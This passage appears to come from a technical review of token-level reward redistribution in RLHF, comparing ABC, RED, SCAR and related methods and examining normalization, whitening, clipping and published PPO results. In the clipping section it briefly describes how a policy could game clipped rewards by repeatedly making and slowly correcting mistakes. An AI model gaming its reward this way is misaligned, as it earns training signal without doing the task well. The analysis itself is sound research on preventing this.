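| "not bad" or "not good", Shapley values | 1.3 | 1.65 | 0.79 |

Several papers use a weight of 0.8, which would be too high in all three cases, though only slightly in the last. These examples were built to show the problem. When the earlier rewards differ by less than the scores do, every weight up to 1 is safe.

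A smaller weight reduces bias but brings back noise, so the best compromise depends on the amount of data. In the two-token example with equal probabilities and a critic that predicts zero, the mean squared error of the gradient with $n$ responses is

$$\frac{(0.45 - 0.265w)^2}{n} + (0.185w)^2.$$

The first term is noise and the second is bias. The best weight is 1 for a single response, 0.58 for 4 responses, 0.19 for 16 and 0.05 for 64. A developer who tunes $w$ with small batches can therefore expect the best weight to fall when scaling up.

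### What the weight sweeps found

Chan and colleagues varied the weight from 0 to 1 in their film-review task, with ten training runs at each value. The average reward rose steadily with the weight. They report a statistically significant improvement over the sparse reward for every weight above 0.1. Li and colleagues ran a similar sweep for RED on the Nectar chat prompts with the original LLaMA model, and the reward also trended upward and peaked at 1.

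RED's sweep used $\lambda = 0.95$, and ABC's probably did too. At that setting, early tokens in a long response receive almost no signal directly from the last token. Raising $w$ therefore increases their direct signal roughly in proportion, so a steady rise is unsurprising. A sweep at $\lambda = 1$ would show whether raising $w$ helps in any other way.

RED's best weight was sometimes below 1. Li and colleagues used 0.5 for both LLaMA3 and Qwen2.5 on summarizing Reddit posts, and they advise running several experiments to find a good value. This adds a setting to tune that the sparse-reward baseline does not have. Cao and colleagues used 0.8 for SCAR on film reviews and instruction tuning and 1 on summarization, but they report no sweep.

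Koo and colleagues first set the weight to 0.8 by hand, following ABC, and then tried to learn it. Their general formula combines several sets of shares:

$$r_t = R \sum_j w_j\,\alpha^{(j)}_t - \beta k_t \quad (t < T),$$

with an additional $w_0 R$ at the last token. Each $\alpha^{(j)}$ is a set of shares from SHAP, LIME or attention that adds up to 1 over the response, and all the weights, including $w_0$, also add up to 1. Bayesian optimization chose the weights. This technique fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next setting to try. Each of the 25 trials trained the policy on 80 responses and measured its average reward on held-out prompts. The first five trials spread their weights evenly over the possible range.

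The learned weights gave mixed results. Compared with the hand-set weight, they raised the average test score on the helpfulness dataset from 5.91 to 5.99 for SHAP and from 5.86 to 6.26 for LIME. On another dataset, UltraFeedback, the scores for both methods fell from 4.46 to 4.37. The version with all three sets of shares gave the plain terminal score a weight of zero. It scored 5.74 on the helpfulness data, against 6.58 for the version that combined SHAP and LIME without attention. An ideal search could not do worse with an extra input, because it could set that input's weight to zero. Koo and colleagues conclude that their search probably needed more trials.

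The design of the search also makes its results hard to interpret. Each trial continued from the best policy found so far, so a later trial could score well because of earlier training rather than its own weights. Starting every trial from the same policy would be fairer but would need more compute.

### Separate returns for the two rewards

A program can calculate one return from the token rewards and another from the terminal score, then add them, instead of mixing the rewards first. Because GAE is linear in the rewards and the critic's predictions, the result is exactly the same as with mixed rewards if both calculations use the same gamma and lambda and the two critics add up to the original critic. Separating the calculations matters only when the two parts have different settings, baselines or normalization.

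A developer could use a different lambda for each kind of reward. Setting lambda to 1 for the terminal score lets it reach every token in full, and setting it to 0.95 for the token rewards limits how much of their noise accumulates. If the token rewards divide the score $R$ equally among the tokens, and the terminal score and token rewards each have a weight of one half, the first token of a 200-token response would directly receive about $0.5R + 0.05R$, compared with about $0.05R$ if lambda were 0.95 for both.

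PRIME, from *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), calculates separate returns for reasoning problems. Its token rewards are log-ratios from a model that trains on whether the final answers are right. PRIME has no critic in its main version and compares several responses to the same prompt. With gamma at 1, its advantage has the form

$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} (c_k - b_c) + (R - b_R),$$

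where $b_c$ is the average token reward in the other responses and $b_R$ is their average outcome. Cui and colleagues keep the returns separate because they expect mixed values to cause numerical instability. PRIME adds its token rewards to the outcome without taking anything away from it, so like RTO it changes the total and is not strictly a redistribution.

### Centering and scaling the response score

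Implementations commonly replace $R$ with $(R - \mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores on reference data. With the sparse reward at $\lambda = 1$, subtracting $\mu$ has no effect on the expected gradient, because it lowers the final reward of every response by the same amount.

Dividing the score by $\sigma$ changes its weight relative to the KL penalty. Maximizing $R/\sigma$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence is the same as maximizing $R$ minus $\beta\sigma$ times the divergence. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2, dividing by it has the same effect on the best policy as doubling the KL coefficient.

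Centering can also turn every token reward in a response negative when the rewards are attention shares or equal shares, because both multiply the score by a positive fraction. If a response scores 5.8 and the mean is 6.5, a token with 30 percent of the attention receives 1.74 before centering and −0.21 after it.

Centering the scores can help when the mean lies between the scores of two options, because the better option then has a positive centered score and the worse one a negative score. Positive shares cannot change those signs, so PPO ranks the two options correctly. In the two-token example, centering on the average of 0.9 gives the second token 0.01 for A and −0.08 for B, which removes the reversal even at $w = 1$.

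The protection fails when both options are on the same side of the mean. If a batch contains many harder prompts and the overall mean is 0, PPO still prefers B. Centering on each prompt's mean is safer but can still fail with more than two options. If a third option, C, scores 0.2 and the mean is 0.67, A's second token receives 0.03 and B's receives 0.11, so PPO again ranks B above A.

If a program subtracts $\mu$ from the score of every partial response but keeps the empty response at zero, the Shapley value of each of the $N$ units falls by exactly $\mu/N$, whatever its original value. Prefix differences cancel $\mu$ only if the program subtracts it from every prefix score, including the prompt's. If it subtracts $\mu$ from the finished response's score alone, the last token's difference falls by the full $\mu$.

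### Why centering token rewards adds a length effect

Centering the rewards after redistribution introduces a length bias. Subtracting the average token reward $m$ from each of $T$ tokens lowers the response's total reward by $mT$, so longer responses lose more when $m$ is positive.

Suppose two responses both score 2, one with 100 tokens and one with 200, and each score is split equally among the response's tokens. The tokens earn 0.02 in the short response and 0.01 in the long one, and the average over all 300 tokens is 0.0133. Subtracting this average from every token reward leaves the short response with a total of +0.67 and the long one with −0.67, although the reward model scored them equally. PRIME's baseline has the same kind of length effect, because it also subtracts an average from every token reward.

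Dividing by the standard deviation of the token rewards can also make the score overwhelm the KL penalty. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 and every response splits its score evenly over 200 tokens, the token rewards have a standard deviation of 0.01. Dividing them by 0.01 turns a difference of 2 points between responses into a difference of 200, while dividing the response scores by their own standard deviation turns it into a difference of 1. If the KL penalty stays the same, it is 200 times weaker relative to the score when the token rewards' standard deviation is used.

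### Whitening rewards and whitening advantages

Some programs normalize the rewards after subtracting the KL penalty, which scales the score and the penalty together. This step, called reward whitening, appears in OpenAI's early RLHF code and as an option in TRL. Both describe the version for rewards as leaving the mean unshifted. In fact, the code subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation and then adds the original mean back:

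$$r_t' = \frac{r_t - m}{s} + m = \frac{r_t}{s} + m\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right).$$

The second term is a fixed amount for every token, so it also rewards or penalizes length unless $m = 0$ or $s = 1$. With the sparse reward and no KL penalty, the two responses that both score 2 get totals of 5.4 for 100 tokens and −1.4 for 200. With equal shares, the totals are about 143 and −139. The last pair is extreme because the token rewards differ only because of length, so the program divides by a very small number. In practice, noise from the KL penalty would shrink the gap.

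OpenAI's early experiments generated responses of a fixed length, so the extra term was the same for all of them and did no harm. When lengths vary, dividing by $s$ without subtracting anything avoids the problem. Chan and colleagues turned off reward whitening in all three tasks, so their results do not show how whitening interacts with ABC.

Advantage whitening happens after GAE. The program subtracts the mean advantage over all tokens in the batch and divides by the standard deviation. Subtracting a constant from every advantage is almost harmless because a constant is a valid baseline. The mean depends slightly on each sampled token, but this matters little in a large batch. Subtracting a constant $m$ from every reward has a larger effect because GAE adds the rewards up. At lambda = 1, it lowers the advantage of token $t$ by $m(T - t + 1)$, which depends on how many tokens the policy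 writes after it.

Whitening divides the advantages by their standard deviation, which changes the size of the policy's steps and so affects comparisons between methods. Splitting the reward equally across tokens usually gives smaller advantages than the sparse reward, so without whitening the policy also takes smaller steps at the same learning rate. Whitening removes most of that difference. The critic's targets should use the unwhitened advantages, because the critic predicts returns on their original scale.

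### Normalizing by position in the response

A single mean and standard deviation may suit neither the start nor the end of a response. In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with a reward model that scores short segments of text. They train the model on ordinary preference pairs, using the average of a response's segment rewards as its overall score, rather than redistributing an existing score.

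A new segment starts wherever the entropy of the next-token distribution, computed with a frozen copy of the starting model, exceeds a threshold, which is 1.75 in the main experiments. The idea is that tokens inside a phrase are easier to predict than the beginning of a new one.

Yin and colleagues found that opening segments, such as greetings, tend to receive low rewards. Subtracting an overall mean makes these rewards strongly negative and discourages the policy from writing polite openings. Their remedy is to let the mean and standard deviation depend on a segment's relative position $p$, which is its index divided by the number of segments:

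$$\text{Mean}(p) = a_\mu \log p + b_\mu, \qquad \text{Std}(p) = a_\sigma \log p + b_\sigma.$$

They fit the four coefficients on 60,000 examples sampled from a preference dataset, using a regression method that limits the influence of outliers. During PPO, they subtract Mean($p$) from each segment's reward, divide by Std($p$), and split the result equally among the segment's tokens.

The table compares four choices for a 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 model. The AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard scores are win rates in percent, and the length is the average number of characters on AlpacaEval 2.

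| Normalization | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.64 | 24.10 | 29.9 | 2,446 |
| Overall mean and deviation | 17.34 | 22.11 | 31.3 | 2,420 |
| Statistics of last segments | 20.30 | 24.72 | 29.2 | 2,551 |
| By position | 31.05 | 34.53 | 34.0 | 2,257 |

Normalizing by position gave the best win rates and the shortest responses. The gain of more than 10 points on the length-corrected test is much larger than the sampling error from its 805 prompts, though the table doesn't show variation between training runs. A mismatch between the two training stages may explain part of the gain. The reward model learns from the average segment reward, while PPO maximizes the sum. Without normalization, a policy can raise the sum by writing more segments with positive rewards. Subtracting an overall mean still allows this if later segments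 usually score above that mean. With position-dependent means, a typical segment adds about zero at any position.

However, the normalizer makes a segment's reward depend on what the policy writes afterwards. The second segment has $p = 0.5$ in a response of four segments and $p = 0.1$ in a response of twenty. PPO ignores this effect, as it does with finished-response splits. Normalizing by absolute position, such as the second segment or the 30th token, would avoid the problem because the text so far determines that position.

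### Spreading a reward within a segment

Yin and colleagues also compared three ways to assign a segment's reward to its tokens. The first gives the full reward to one token and zero to the others, the second gives the full reward to every token, and the third divides it equally among them.

| Payment | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 25.98 | 34.53 | 39.1 | 2,666 |
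| Repeated at every token | 26.34 | 23.48 | 23.0 | 1,795 |
| Divided equally | 31.05 | 34.53 | 34.0 | 2,257 |

Repeating a segment's reward at every token changes the objective, since the reward for a 20-token segment then counts 20 times. Giving the reward once and dividing it equally among the tokens produce the same total, so they differ only in timing. Equal division did better on the length-corrected test, worse on Arena-Hard and tied on the third measure. This is weak evidence that spreading a reward over a few tokens helps beyond its effect on length.

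Yin and colleagues suggest that the zeros in the first method dilute the strongly negative rewards that would discourage long responses. But adding zeros does not change a sum, so at lambda = 1 the tokens before a segment have the same return under both methods. Any dilution must come from a lower lambda or from a later step such as whitening.

Dividing a segment's reward equally among its tokens makes each token's reward depend on the rest of the segment, but this bias cannot extend to other segments. With the cutoffs that worked well, from 1.75 to 2.25, segments averaged 10 to 22 tokens, much shorter than a whole response.

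Yin and colleagues also tested rewarding each segment directly with a standard reward model, which meant scoring unfinished text. The length-corrected win rate fell to 14.39 percent, below the untrained policy's 18.89, and the average response shrank from 1,473 characters to 691. If each segment's reward was the model's score for the text so far, the total was a sum of prefix scores, whereas RED sums the differences between them. A sum of prefix scores grows or shrinks with the number of segments, so if the scores were negative, the policy could get a higher total by stopping early.

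### Clipping

Clipping limits extreme values. If a program clips $R$ before splitting it, the token rewards add up to the clipped score and nothing else changes. When the token rewards are differences between prefix scores, the program can clip every prefix score before taking the differences. The token rewards then add up to the clipped final score minus the clipped prompt score.

Clipping the token rewards themselves changes their total. The four-token example had rewards of 1.5, −0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, which add up to 2. Limiting each to the range from −0.5 to 0.5 gives 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, which add up to 0.7.

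A policy can exploit such a limit. Suppose one bad token lowers the prefix score by 2 and four later tokens each raise it by 0.5. The score ends where it started, but clipping reduces the bad token's penalty to 0.5, so the rewards sum to 1.5. The policy could repeat this, gaining reward each time it makes a mistake and slowly corrects it.

To prevent this, the program can restore the correct total by adding the amount that clipping removed to the last token's reward. For prefix differences, the text before token $t$ still determines all the clipped rewards before it, so the expected gradient at lambda = 1 is also unchanged. But the last token may receive a large correction, which clipping was supposed to prevent.

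### A safe order of operations

The following order keeps the total under control:

1. Find the last real token of each response and build a mask that excludes the prompt and the padding.
2. Score the response, then center, scale or clip the score. For prefix differences, apply the same change to every prefix score.
3. Redistribute the score and check that the token rewards have the right total.
4. Mix them with the terminal score.
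5. Subtract the KL penalty and run GAE as usual, storing the critic's targets.
6. Whiten the advantages over the unmasked tokens.

The right total in step 3 is the processed score or, for prefix differences, that score minus the processed score of the prompt.

Padding can easily make these rewards wrong. Programs add meaningless tokens to shorter responses so that every sequence in a batch has the same length, and a reward model may give those positions arbitrary scores. If a program takes prefix differences across the padding, the total becomes the score at the last padded position minus the prompt's score, and $R$ cancels out. The pseudocode that Li and colleagues published for RED finds the end-of-sequence token but shows no mask. It also takes differences over the prompt's tokens, so a working program must select the response tokens before it combines these rewards with the KL penalty.

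Errors in aligning rewards with tokens are harder to notice. The reward model's output at a token's position is the score *after* that token. If the program shifts the outputs by one position, each token receives its neighbor's reward while the total stays almost the same. A short test response in which one word clearly changes the score would reveal the shift.

The policy and the reward model may also tokenize text differently. Chan and colleagues require both to use the same tokenizer and leave converting rewards between tokenizers to future work. When rewards are differences between prefix scores, one option is to score the text only where both tokenizers have a boundary and assign each change in score to the policy token that ends there. The models' chat formats also need to match. Yin and colleagues removed an extra end marker from the Phi-3 format because it was incompatible with their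 setup.

Responses cut off at the length limit need a separate rule because they have no end-of-sequence token, and many reward models are trained to output their score at that token. When Yin and colleagues had to shorten responses for reward-model training, they replaced the last remaining token with an end-of-sequence token. This lets the model output a score there, but it also trains the model on cut-off answers that appear to end normally.

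Cao and colleagues used a penalty of −1 for summaries that were too long. Replacing the score with −1 before splitting it by attention gives every token a slightly negative reward, including those in a good opening. Replacing it after the split means the token rewards no longer add up to the score. Adding the penalty separately at the last token avoids both problems.

For prefix differences, the link with the critic can be used to test the whole calculation by running GAE twice, with gamma set to 1 and any KL coefficient, as long as both runs use the same one. The first run uses the mixed rewards and critic $V$. The second uses the sparse reward and critic $V + w\Phi$, with the value after the last token kept at zero. Before whitening, the two sets of advantages should agree at every token and for every lambda, apart from rounding. Testing on a padded batch with responses of different lengths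 would also catch many errors in masking and at the end of the response.

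## What the PPO comparisons measured

Four papers compared redistributed rewards with the sparse reward in PPO, and redistribution gave higher reward-model scores in most of the comparisons. But splitting the reward equally among tokens sometimes did nearly as well as methods that try to find the important tokens, and independent judges often had little preference between the trained models. ABC beat the sparse reward in three of the papers and lost to it in the fourth.

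### ABC and equal shares

In early 2024, Chan and colleagues tested ABC on three tasks. GPT-2 wrote positive film reviews, which a sentiment classifier scored. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, summarized Reddit posts. A 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model gave helpful answers in dialogue. Within each task, all methods used the same PPO settings. The table gives average scores during training, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

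| Task | Sparse reward | Equal shares | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 8.32 ± 0.16 |
| Summarization | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.18 ± 0.17 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 6.55 ± 0.04 |

An average over training rises if a method learns faster, ends with a better policy, or both. On film reviews, with ten training runs per method, ABC reached the sparse reward's best score in fewer than half as many steps and finished with a higher score. On summarization, the intervals overlap, so there is no clear difference.

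In dialogue, ABC scored 0.77 points higher than the sparse reward, and equal shares scored 0.66 higher. Most of ABC's gain therefore came from spreading the score over the response rather than from the attention weights. On film reviews, equal shares did worse than the sparse reward, so the attention weights must have helped there, but only when they came from the reward model. When Chan and colleagues used the policy's own attention instead, the film-review scores were about the same as with the sparse reward.

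The experiment with longer film reviews mainly measured how often training fails. Only the sparse-reward runs became unstable as the reviews grew longer, while every method with token rewards scored higher on long reviews than on short ones. This is good evidence that token rewards make PPO less sensitive to its settings, but tuning the sparse reward for long responses might have prevented the failures.

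Chan and colleagues also had a language model compare the dialogue answers on AlpacaEval 2. It chose ABC's answers over those from the sparse reward 69.32 percent of the time, with a margin of error of 1.62 points. That margin is about the standard error for the benchmark's 805 prompts, so it doesn't account for differences between training runs. The comparison didn't include equal shares, which might have beaten the sparse reward by nearly as much.

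### RED on three base models

In the 2025 version of their paper, Li and colleagues tested RED on the original LLaMA (7 billion parameters), LLaMA3 (8 billion) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion). They used the Nectar chat prompts and TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts to summarize. GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with those of the starting model. In the table, the GPT-4 margin is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

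| Dataset and model | Starting score | Sparse reward | ABC | RED | GPT-4 margin, sparse | GPT-4 margin, RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar, LLaMA | −1.845 | 1.455 | −0.428 | 3.475 | 2.0 | 39.0 |
| Nectar, LLaMA3 | 2.513 | 3.965 | 2.482 | 5.625 | 12.5 | 13.0 |
| Nectar, Qwen2.5 | −1.014 | 4.155 | – | 4.504 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| TL;DR, LLaMA | −0.051 | 0.218 | 0.151 | 0.222 | 15.0 | 33.0 |
| TL;DR, LLaMA3 | −0.096 | 1.883 | 1.682 | 1.986 | 59.5 | 57.0 |
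| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 | −3.022 | 0.623 | – | 1.668 | 31.0 | 44.0 |

RED had the highest reward-model score in all six rows, but its GPT-4 margin was clearly larger than the sparse reward's in only three. In the other three, the two margins were within 3 points of each other. The reward model and GPT-4 evidently measured different things. On Nectar with LLaMA3, RED raised the score by 1.66 points over the sparse reward but the GPT-4 margin by only half a point. On TL;DR with LLaMA, it raised the score by 0.004 and the margin by 18 points.

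GPT-4 also compared RED's answers directly with those of models trained on the sparse reward. On Nectar, RED won 33.0 percent of comparisons and lost 19.5 percent with LLaMA, and won 41.0 percent and lost 29.0 percent with LLaMA3. On TL;DR, it won 51.5 percent and lost 43.5 percent with LLaMA, and won 51.5 percent and lost 46.0 percent with LLaMA3. Every percentage is a multiple of 0.5, which suggests 200 comparisons per test and a standard error of 5 to 7 points for each margin. The Nectar results therefore favour RED, while the TL;DR results are compatible with no difference.

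Human judges gave RED a clearer lead. Twenty people answered ten questions per dataset. For each question they picked the best of three responses, and they could pick more than one. On Nectar they chose the RED model's response 42.0 percent of the time, the sparse-reward model's 23.5 percent and the starting model's 20.0 percent. On TL;DR the figures were 46.5, 36.5 and 10.0 percent. If all the participants saw the same ten questions, each dataset's results depend on only ten prompts.

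Li and colleagues list 5,000 training prompts for Nectar and 92,846 for TL;DR, with three passes over each. With 8 responses on each of 8 GPUs, that is about 230 batches for Nectar and 4,350 for TL;DR. Prefix differences give the critic a head start, which should matter most in a short run. Consistent with this, RED's lead in score was much larger on Nectar than on TL;DR for LLaMA and LLaMA3. For Qwen2.5, however, the lead was smaller on Nectar (0.35) than on TL;DR (1.05).

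### Two rewards at once

In a third task, Li and colleagues used a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. They redistributed the two scores separately and combined them in one of two ways. The simpler method used half of the helpfulness score minus the cost as the reward. The Lagrangian method calculated separate advantages and adjusted the weight on cost during training. Higher helpfulness and lower cost are better.

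| Model and method | Helpfulness, sparse | Helpfulness, RED | Cost, sparse | Cost, RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, fixed weights | 1.675 | 1.714 | 0.674 | 0.406 |
| LLaMA, Lagrangian | 1.382 | 1.549 | −0.184 | −0.280 |
| LLaMA3, fixed weights | 14.870 | 14.242 | −0.445 | −0.766 |
| LLaMA3, Lagrangian | 15.363 | 16.571 | 0.033 | −0.102 |

RED improved both scores in three of the four cases. In the fourth, LLaMA3 with fixed weights, helpfulness fell below the starting model's 14.423. PPO was maximizing half the difference between the scores, and before the KL penalty this was slightly lower with RED (7.50) than with the sparse reward (7.66). GPT-4 still preferred RED's answers by 46.5 to 27.0 percent, probably because it was instructed to put harmlessness first.

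### What RED's ablations tested

Li and colleagues use the noise test described earlier to support a broad claim, that even a poor redistribution can produce good results. (The text names LLaMA as the model, while the figure's caption names LLaMA3.) If $n_j$ is the noise at token $j$ and $a$ its strength, the return-to-go of token $t$ changes from $G_t$ to

$$G_t - a\sum_{j<t} n_j.$$

The correction at the last token keeps the total unchanged, so it cancels the noise at token $t$ and later tokens and leaves only the earlier noise. This noise does not depend on the token the policy chooses, whereas the earlier rewards subtracted under attention shares do. The test therefore shows that RED tolerates a noisier gradient, but it does not show that PPO tolerates systematic errors in credit.

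The same paper's results for ABC are evidence against the broader claim. ABC also keeps the total reward equal to the response score, but it scored below the sparse reward in all four of Li and colleagues' PPO comparisons.

In the other ablation, Li and colleagues added the bare prompt's score back, divided equally among all the tokens. On Nectar with LLaMA, the test score fell from 3.475 to 2.772. They conclude that subtracting the prompt's score helps. But that score is the same for every response to a prompt, so a critic that has adapted to the rewards would remove its effect.

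Spreading the score equally is a more likely cause, because it makes the reward depend on length. Suppose the prompt's score is 2 and the policy can stop at token 10 or continue to token 20. If it stops, token 10 receives 0.2 of the added reward. If it continues, the return-to-go from token 10 includes 11 rewards of 0.1, or 1.1. At $\lambda = 0.95$ with a critic that predicts zero, the added rewards contribute 0.2 and 0.86 to token 10's advantage estimate. They therefore favor continuing after prompts with positive scores and stopping after prompts with negative ones. The critic also had only about 230 batches to learn the added rewards.

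The difference could also be due to chance. The two versions had almost the same scores on the training prompts, 3.345 and 3.339, and their answers outscored the starting model's on 97.83 and 97.54 percent of test prompts. If subtracting the prompt's score sped up learning, the training scores should differ too. A cleaner ablation would add the prompt's score back only at the first token, where it couldn't depend on length, and repeat each run with several random seeds.

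RED's main result, a 2.02-point lead over the sparse reward on the test prompts, was only 1.19 points on the training prompts. About 40 percent of the test lead arose because the sparse-reward policy's score fell from 2.156 on the training prompts to 1.455 on the test prompts, while RED's rose slightly, from 3.345 to 3.475. Faster credit assignment does not obviously explain why the lead was larger on the test prompts.

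### RED without a critic

If prefix differences help by improving the critic's predictions, they should help less in an algorithm that has no critic. Li and colleagues ran one such algorithm, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO). It samples several responses to a prompt, four in these experiments, and compares each score with the average of the others:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j.$$

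In the standard version, every token in response $i$ gets this weight. If a program adds up the token rewards before applying the formula, RLOO, RLOO with ABC and RLOO with RED would make the same updates apart from random variation. ABC's rewards add up to $R_i$, and RED's add up to $R_i$ minus the prompt's score, which cancels because all four responses share the prompt.

The published scores differ, however. The table gives the results for LLaMA.

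| | Sparse reward | ABC | RED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar, training prompts | 1.264 | – | 0.298 |
| Nectar, test prompts | −0.079 | −0.724 | 0.253 |
| TL;DR, training prompts | 0.192 | – | 0.189 |
| TL;DR, test prompts | 0.202 | 0.197 | 0.205 |

Li and colleagues do not explain how the token rewards enter RLOO. Their pseudocode stops at the final token rewards, and they say only that these rewards work with any reinforcement learning algorithm. If their implementation used each response's total reward, the differences in the table are noise between runs. Those differences span almost a full point on the Nectar test set, more than the 0.70 that separated RED from its bare-prompt ablation.

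The program could instead have given each token its own return-to-go and subtracted the average total of the other responses. With prefix differences, the weight for token $t$ would be

$$R_i - \Phi(s_t) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\bigl[R_j - \Phi(s_1)\bigr].$$

The expected gradient would still be correct, because the terms after $R_i$ are independent of the choice of token $t$. But the baseline could be very poor late in the response. Suppose the earlier four-token response, with a score of 2 and prefix scores of 0, 1.5, 1 and 1.8 before its tokens, is compared with other responses that also average 2. Standard RLOO gives every token a weight of zero because the response is average, while this version gives weights of 0, −1.5, −1 and −1.8. A PPO critic would learn to remove these offsets, but RLOO has no critic.

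A program could also have weighted each token by its immediate reward, but that would ignore the token's effect on everything after it and would generally bias the gradient.

(The list of settings also gives a top-k of 1 for sampling. Taken literally, the policy would always pick its most probable token, so all four responses would be the same and standard RLOO would have nothing to compare. Li and colleagues may have meant top-p, a different sampling setting for which 1 means no restriction.)

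Whichever calculation was used, RED's benefit was smaller and less consistent in RLOO, which has no critic, than in PPO. On Nectar, RED raised the score by 0.33 points on the test prompts, compared with 2.02 in PPO, but lowered it by almost a point on the training prompts. On TL;DR the differences were negligible. However, GPT-4 preferred RLOO with RED to plain RLOO on Nectar by 52.0 to 31.5 percent, a wider margin than RED had in PPO.

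On the safety task, RED raised RLOO's helpfulness score from 1.326 to 2.270, but it also raised the cost score from 0.852 to 2.049, and the share of safe answers fell from 44 to 37 percent. RED again did worse on its training objective, half the difference between the two scores, which fell from 0.24 to 0.11. These results fit the idea that prefix differences work mainly through the critic, but the evidence is weak because the RLOO calculation is unknown.

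### Shapley values in two papers

Cao and colleagues tested SCAR on the same three kinds of task as Chan and colleagues and averaged the results over five random seeds. For film reviews and dialogue, they reused Chan and colleagues' code with GPT-2 and OpenLLaMA. They had trouble reproducing the summarization results, so for that task they switched to another code base, with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and a reward model of the same size. They report scores on test prompts after training.

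| Task | Sparse reward | Equal shares | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6.86 ± 0.86 | 7.73 ± 0.02 | 9.27 ± 0.00 |
| Summarization | 1.60 ± 0.11 | 1.68 ± 0.02 | 4.35 ± 0.11 |
| Dialogue | 6.93 ± 0.00 | 6.17 ± 0.00 | 7.31 ± 0.01 |

SCAR had the highest score on every task. On summarization, ABC reached 2.85, well above the sparse reward but far below SCAR. Some margins of error are surprisingly small for five separate PPO runs, so they may not include all the variation between runs.

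The differences were smaller when language models judged the outputs. SCAR's summaries won 61.2 percent of comparisons against the sparse reward's and 60.3 percent against ABC's. In dialogue, SCAR won 56.3 percent against the sparse reward and 54.9 percent against ABC. Its margins over the two were thus almost the same, even though ABC's summaries scored 1.25 points higher than the sparse reward's.

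SCAR also needs more compute per step, because it has to score many partial versions of each response. On summarization, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU hours when Shapley values were computed for single tokens and 7 when they were computed for phrases. The phrase version learned about as well and reached higher scores than the baselines in the same GPU time, though this comparison used one run per method. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025) presents the SCAR experiments again as part of a research proposal. Zhang is one of SCAR's two lead authors, so this is not an independent replication.

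Koo and colleagues got a different result using Shapley values. They used the same OpenLLaMA policy and reward model for dialogue, and also trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on UltraFeedback. In both cases they redistributed 80 percent of the score. The win rates are percentages against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length.

| Method | Dialogue score | Dialogue win rate | UltraFeedback score | UltraFeedback win rate |
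|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward | 5.94 | 48.7 | 4.35 | 57.6 |
| Attention shares (ABC) | 6.24 | 51.4 | 4.42 | 61.4 |
| SHAP | 5.91 | 54.0 | 4.46 | 53.8 |
| LIME | 5.86 | 54.4 | 4.46 | 59.2 |

In dialogue, attention shares had the highest reward-model score, and SHAP and LIME scored slightly below the sparse reward. But the judge ranked SHAP and LIME first. Koo and colleagues suggest that these methods avoid fitting the reward model too closely. That explanation doesn't hold on UltraFeedback, where SHAP raised the reward-model score but had the lowest win rate.

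The softmax may explain why Shapley values did better in SCAR. SCAR uses the values directly as rewards, including negative ones, whereas Koo and colleagues first convert them to positive shares with a softmax. A token that raised the score by 0.5 gets only $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ times the share of a token that had no effect. In a long response, where most attributions are small, the shares are often nearly equal. Cao and colleagues found that equal shares did worse than the sparse reward on this dialogue task, which is consistent with this explanation. The two methods also divided the text differently, since SCAR can treat a phrase or sentence as one unit.

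Results for equal shares conflict. Chan and colleagues found them worse than the sparse reward on film reviews and better in dialogue, while Cao and colleagues found the reverse on both tasks, using largely the same code. In dialogue, the different measurements could explain the conflict. A policy trained with equal shares may improve quickly, which raises the average during training, but end up worse, which lowers the final test score. A biased gradient would produce this pattern. On film reviews, the sparse reward's scores varied so much across Cao and colleagues' runs that the 0.87-point difference could be chance. Cao and colleagues also used batches of 128 responses, while Chan and colleagues used 16.

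### Why ABC wins in some papers and loses in others

ABC's results divide neatly by paper.

| Comparison | Sparse reward | ABC |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, film reviews | 7.21 | 8.32 |
| Chan and colleagues, summarization | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Chan and colleagues, dialogue | 5.78 | 6.55 |
| Cao and colleagues, summarization | 1.60 | 2.85 |
| Koo and colleagues, dialogue | 5.94 | 6.24 |
| Koo and colleagues, UltraFeedback | 4.35 | 4.42 |
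| Li and colleagues, Nectar, LLaMA | 1.455 | −0.428 |
| Li and colleagues, Nectar, LLaMA3 | 3.965 | 2.482 |
| Li and colleagues, TL;DR, LLaMA | 0.218 | 0.151 |
| Li and colleagues, TL;DR, LLaMA3 | 1.883 | 1.682 |

Li and colleagues suggest that attention weights do not capture what determined the reward model's score. This is plausible, but the same flaw should also have hurt ABC in the other papers. The position of the tokens that receive the most attention could matter more. In an example from Cao and colleagues, ABC gives much of a film review's score to the final full stop and almost nothing to the earlier words, so the redistributed reward is similar to the sparse reward. Another reward model might attend mostly to the opening, leaving late tokens with little reward. Plotting the average share at each position for every reward model would show whether this explains the conflicting results.

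The critic is another possible explanation. In the TRL code that Chan and colleagues and Koo and colleagues used, the critic shares its layers with the policy, so large value targets can disturb the policy. ABC makes those targets smaller. Li and colleagues list separate learning rates for the policy and the critic, which suggests separate networks. If so, ABC would lose this benefit but keep its bias. ABC's gain in Cao and colleagues' summarization experiment, which used different code, would count against this explanation if the critic there was also separate.

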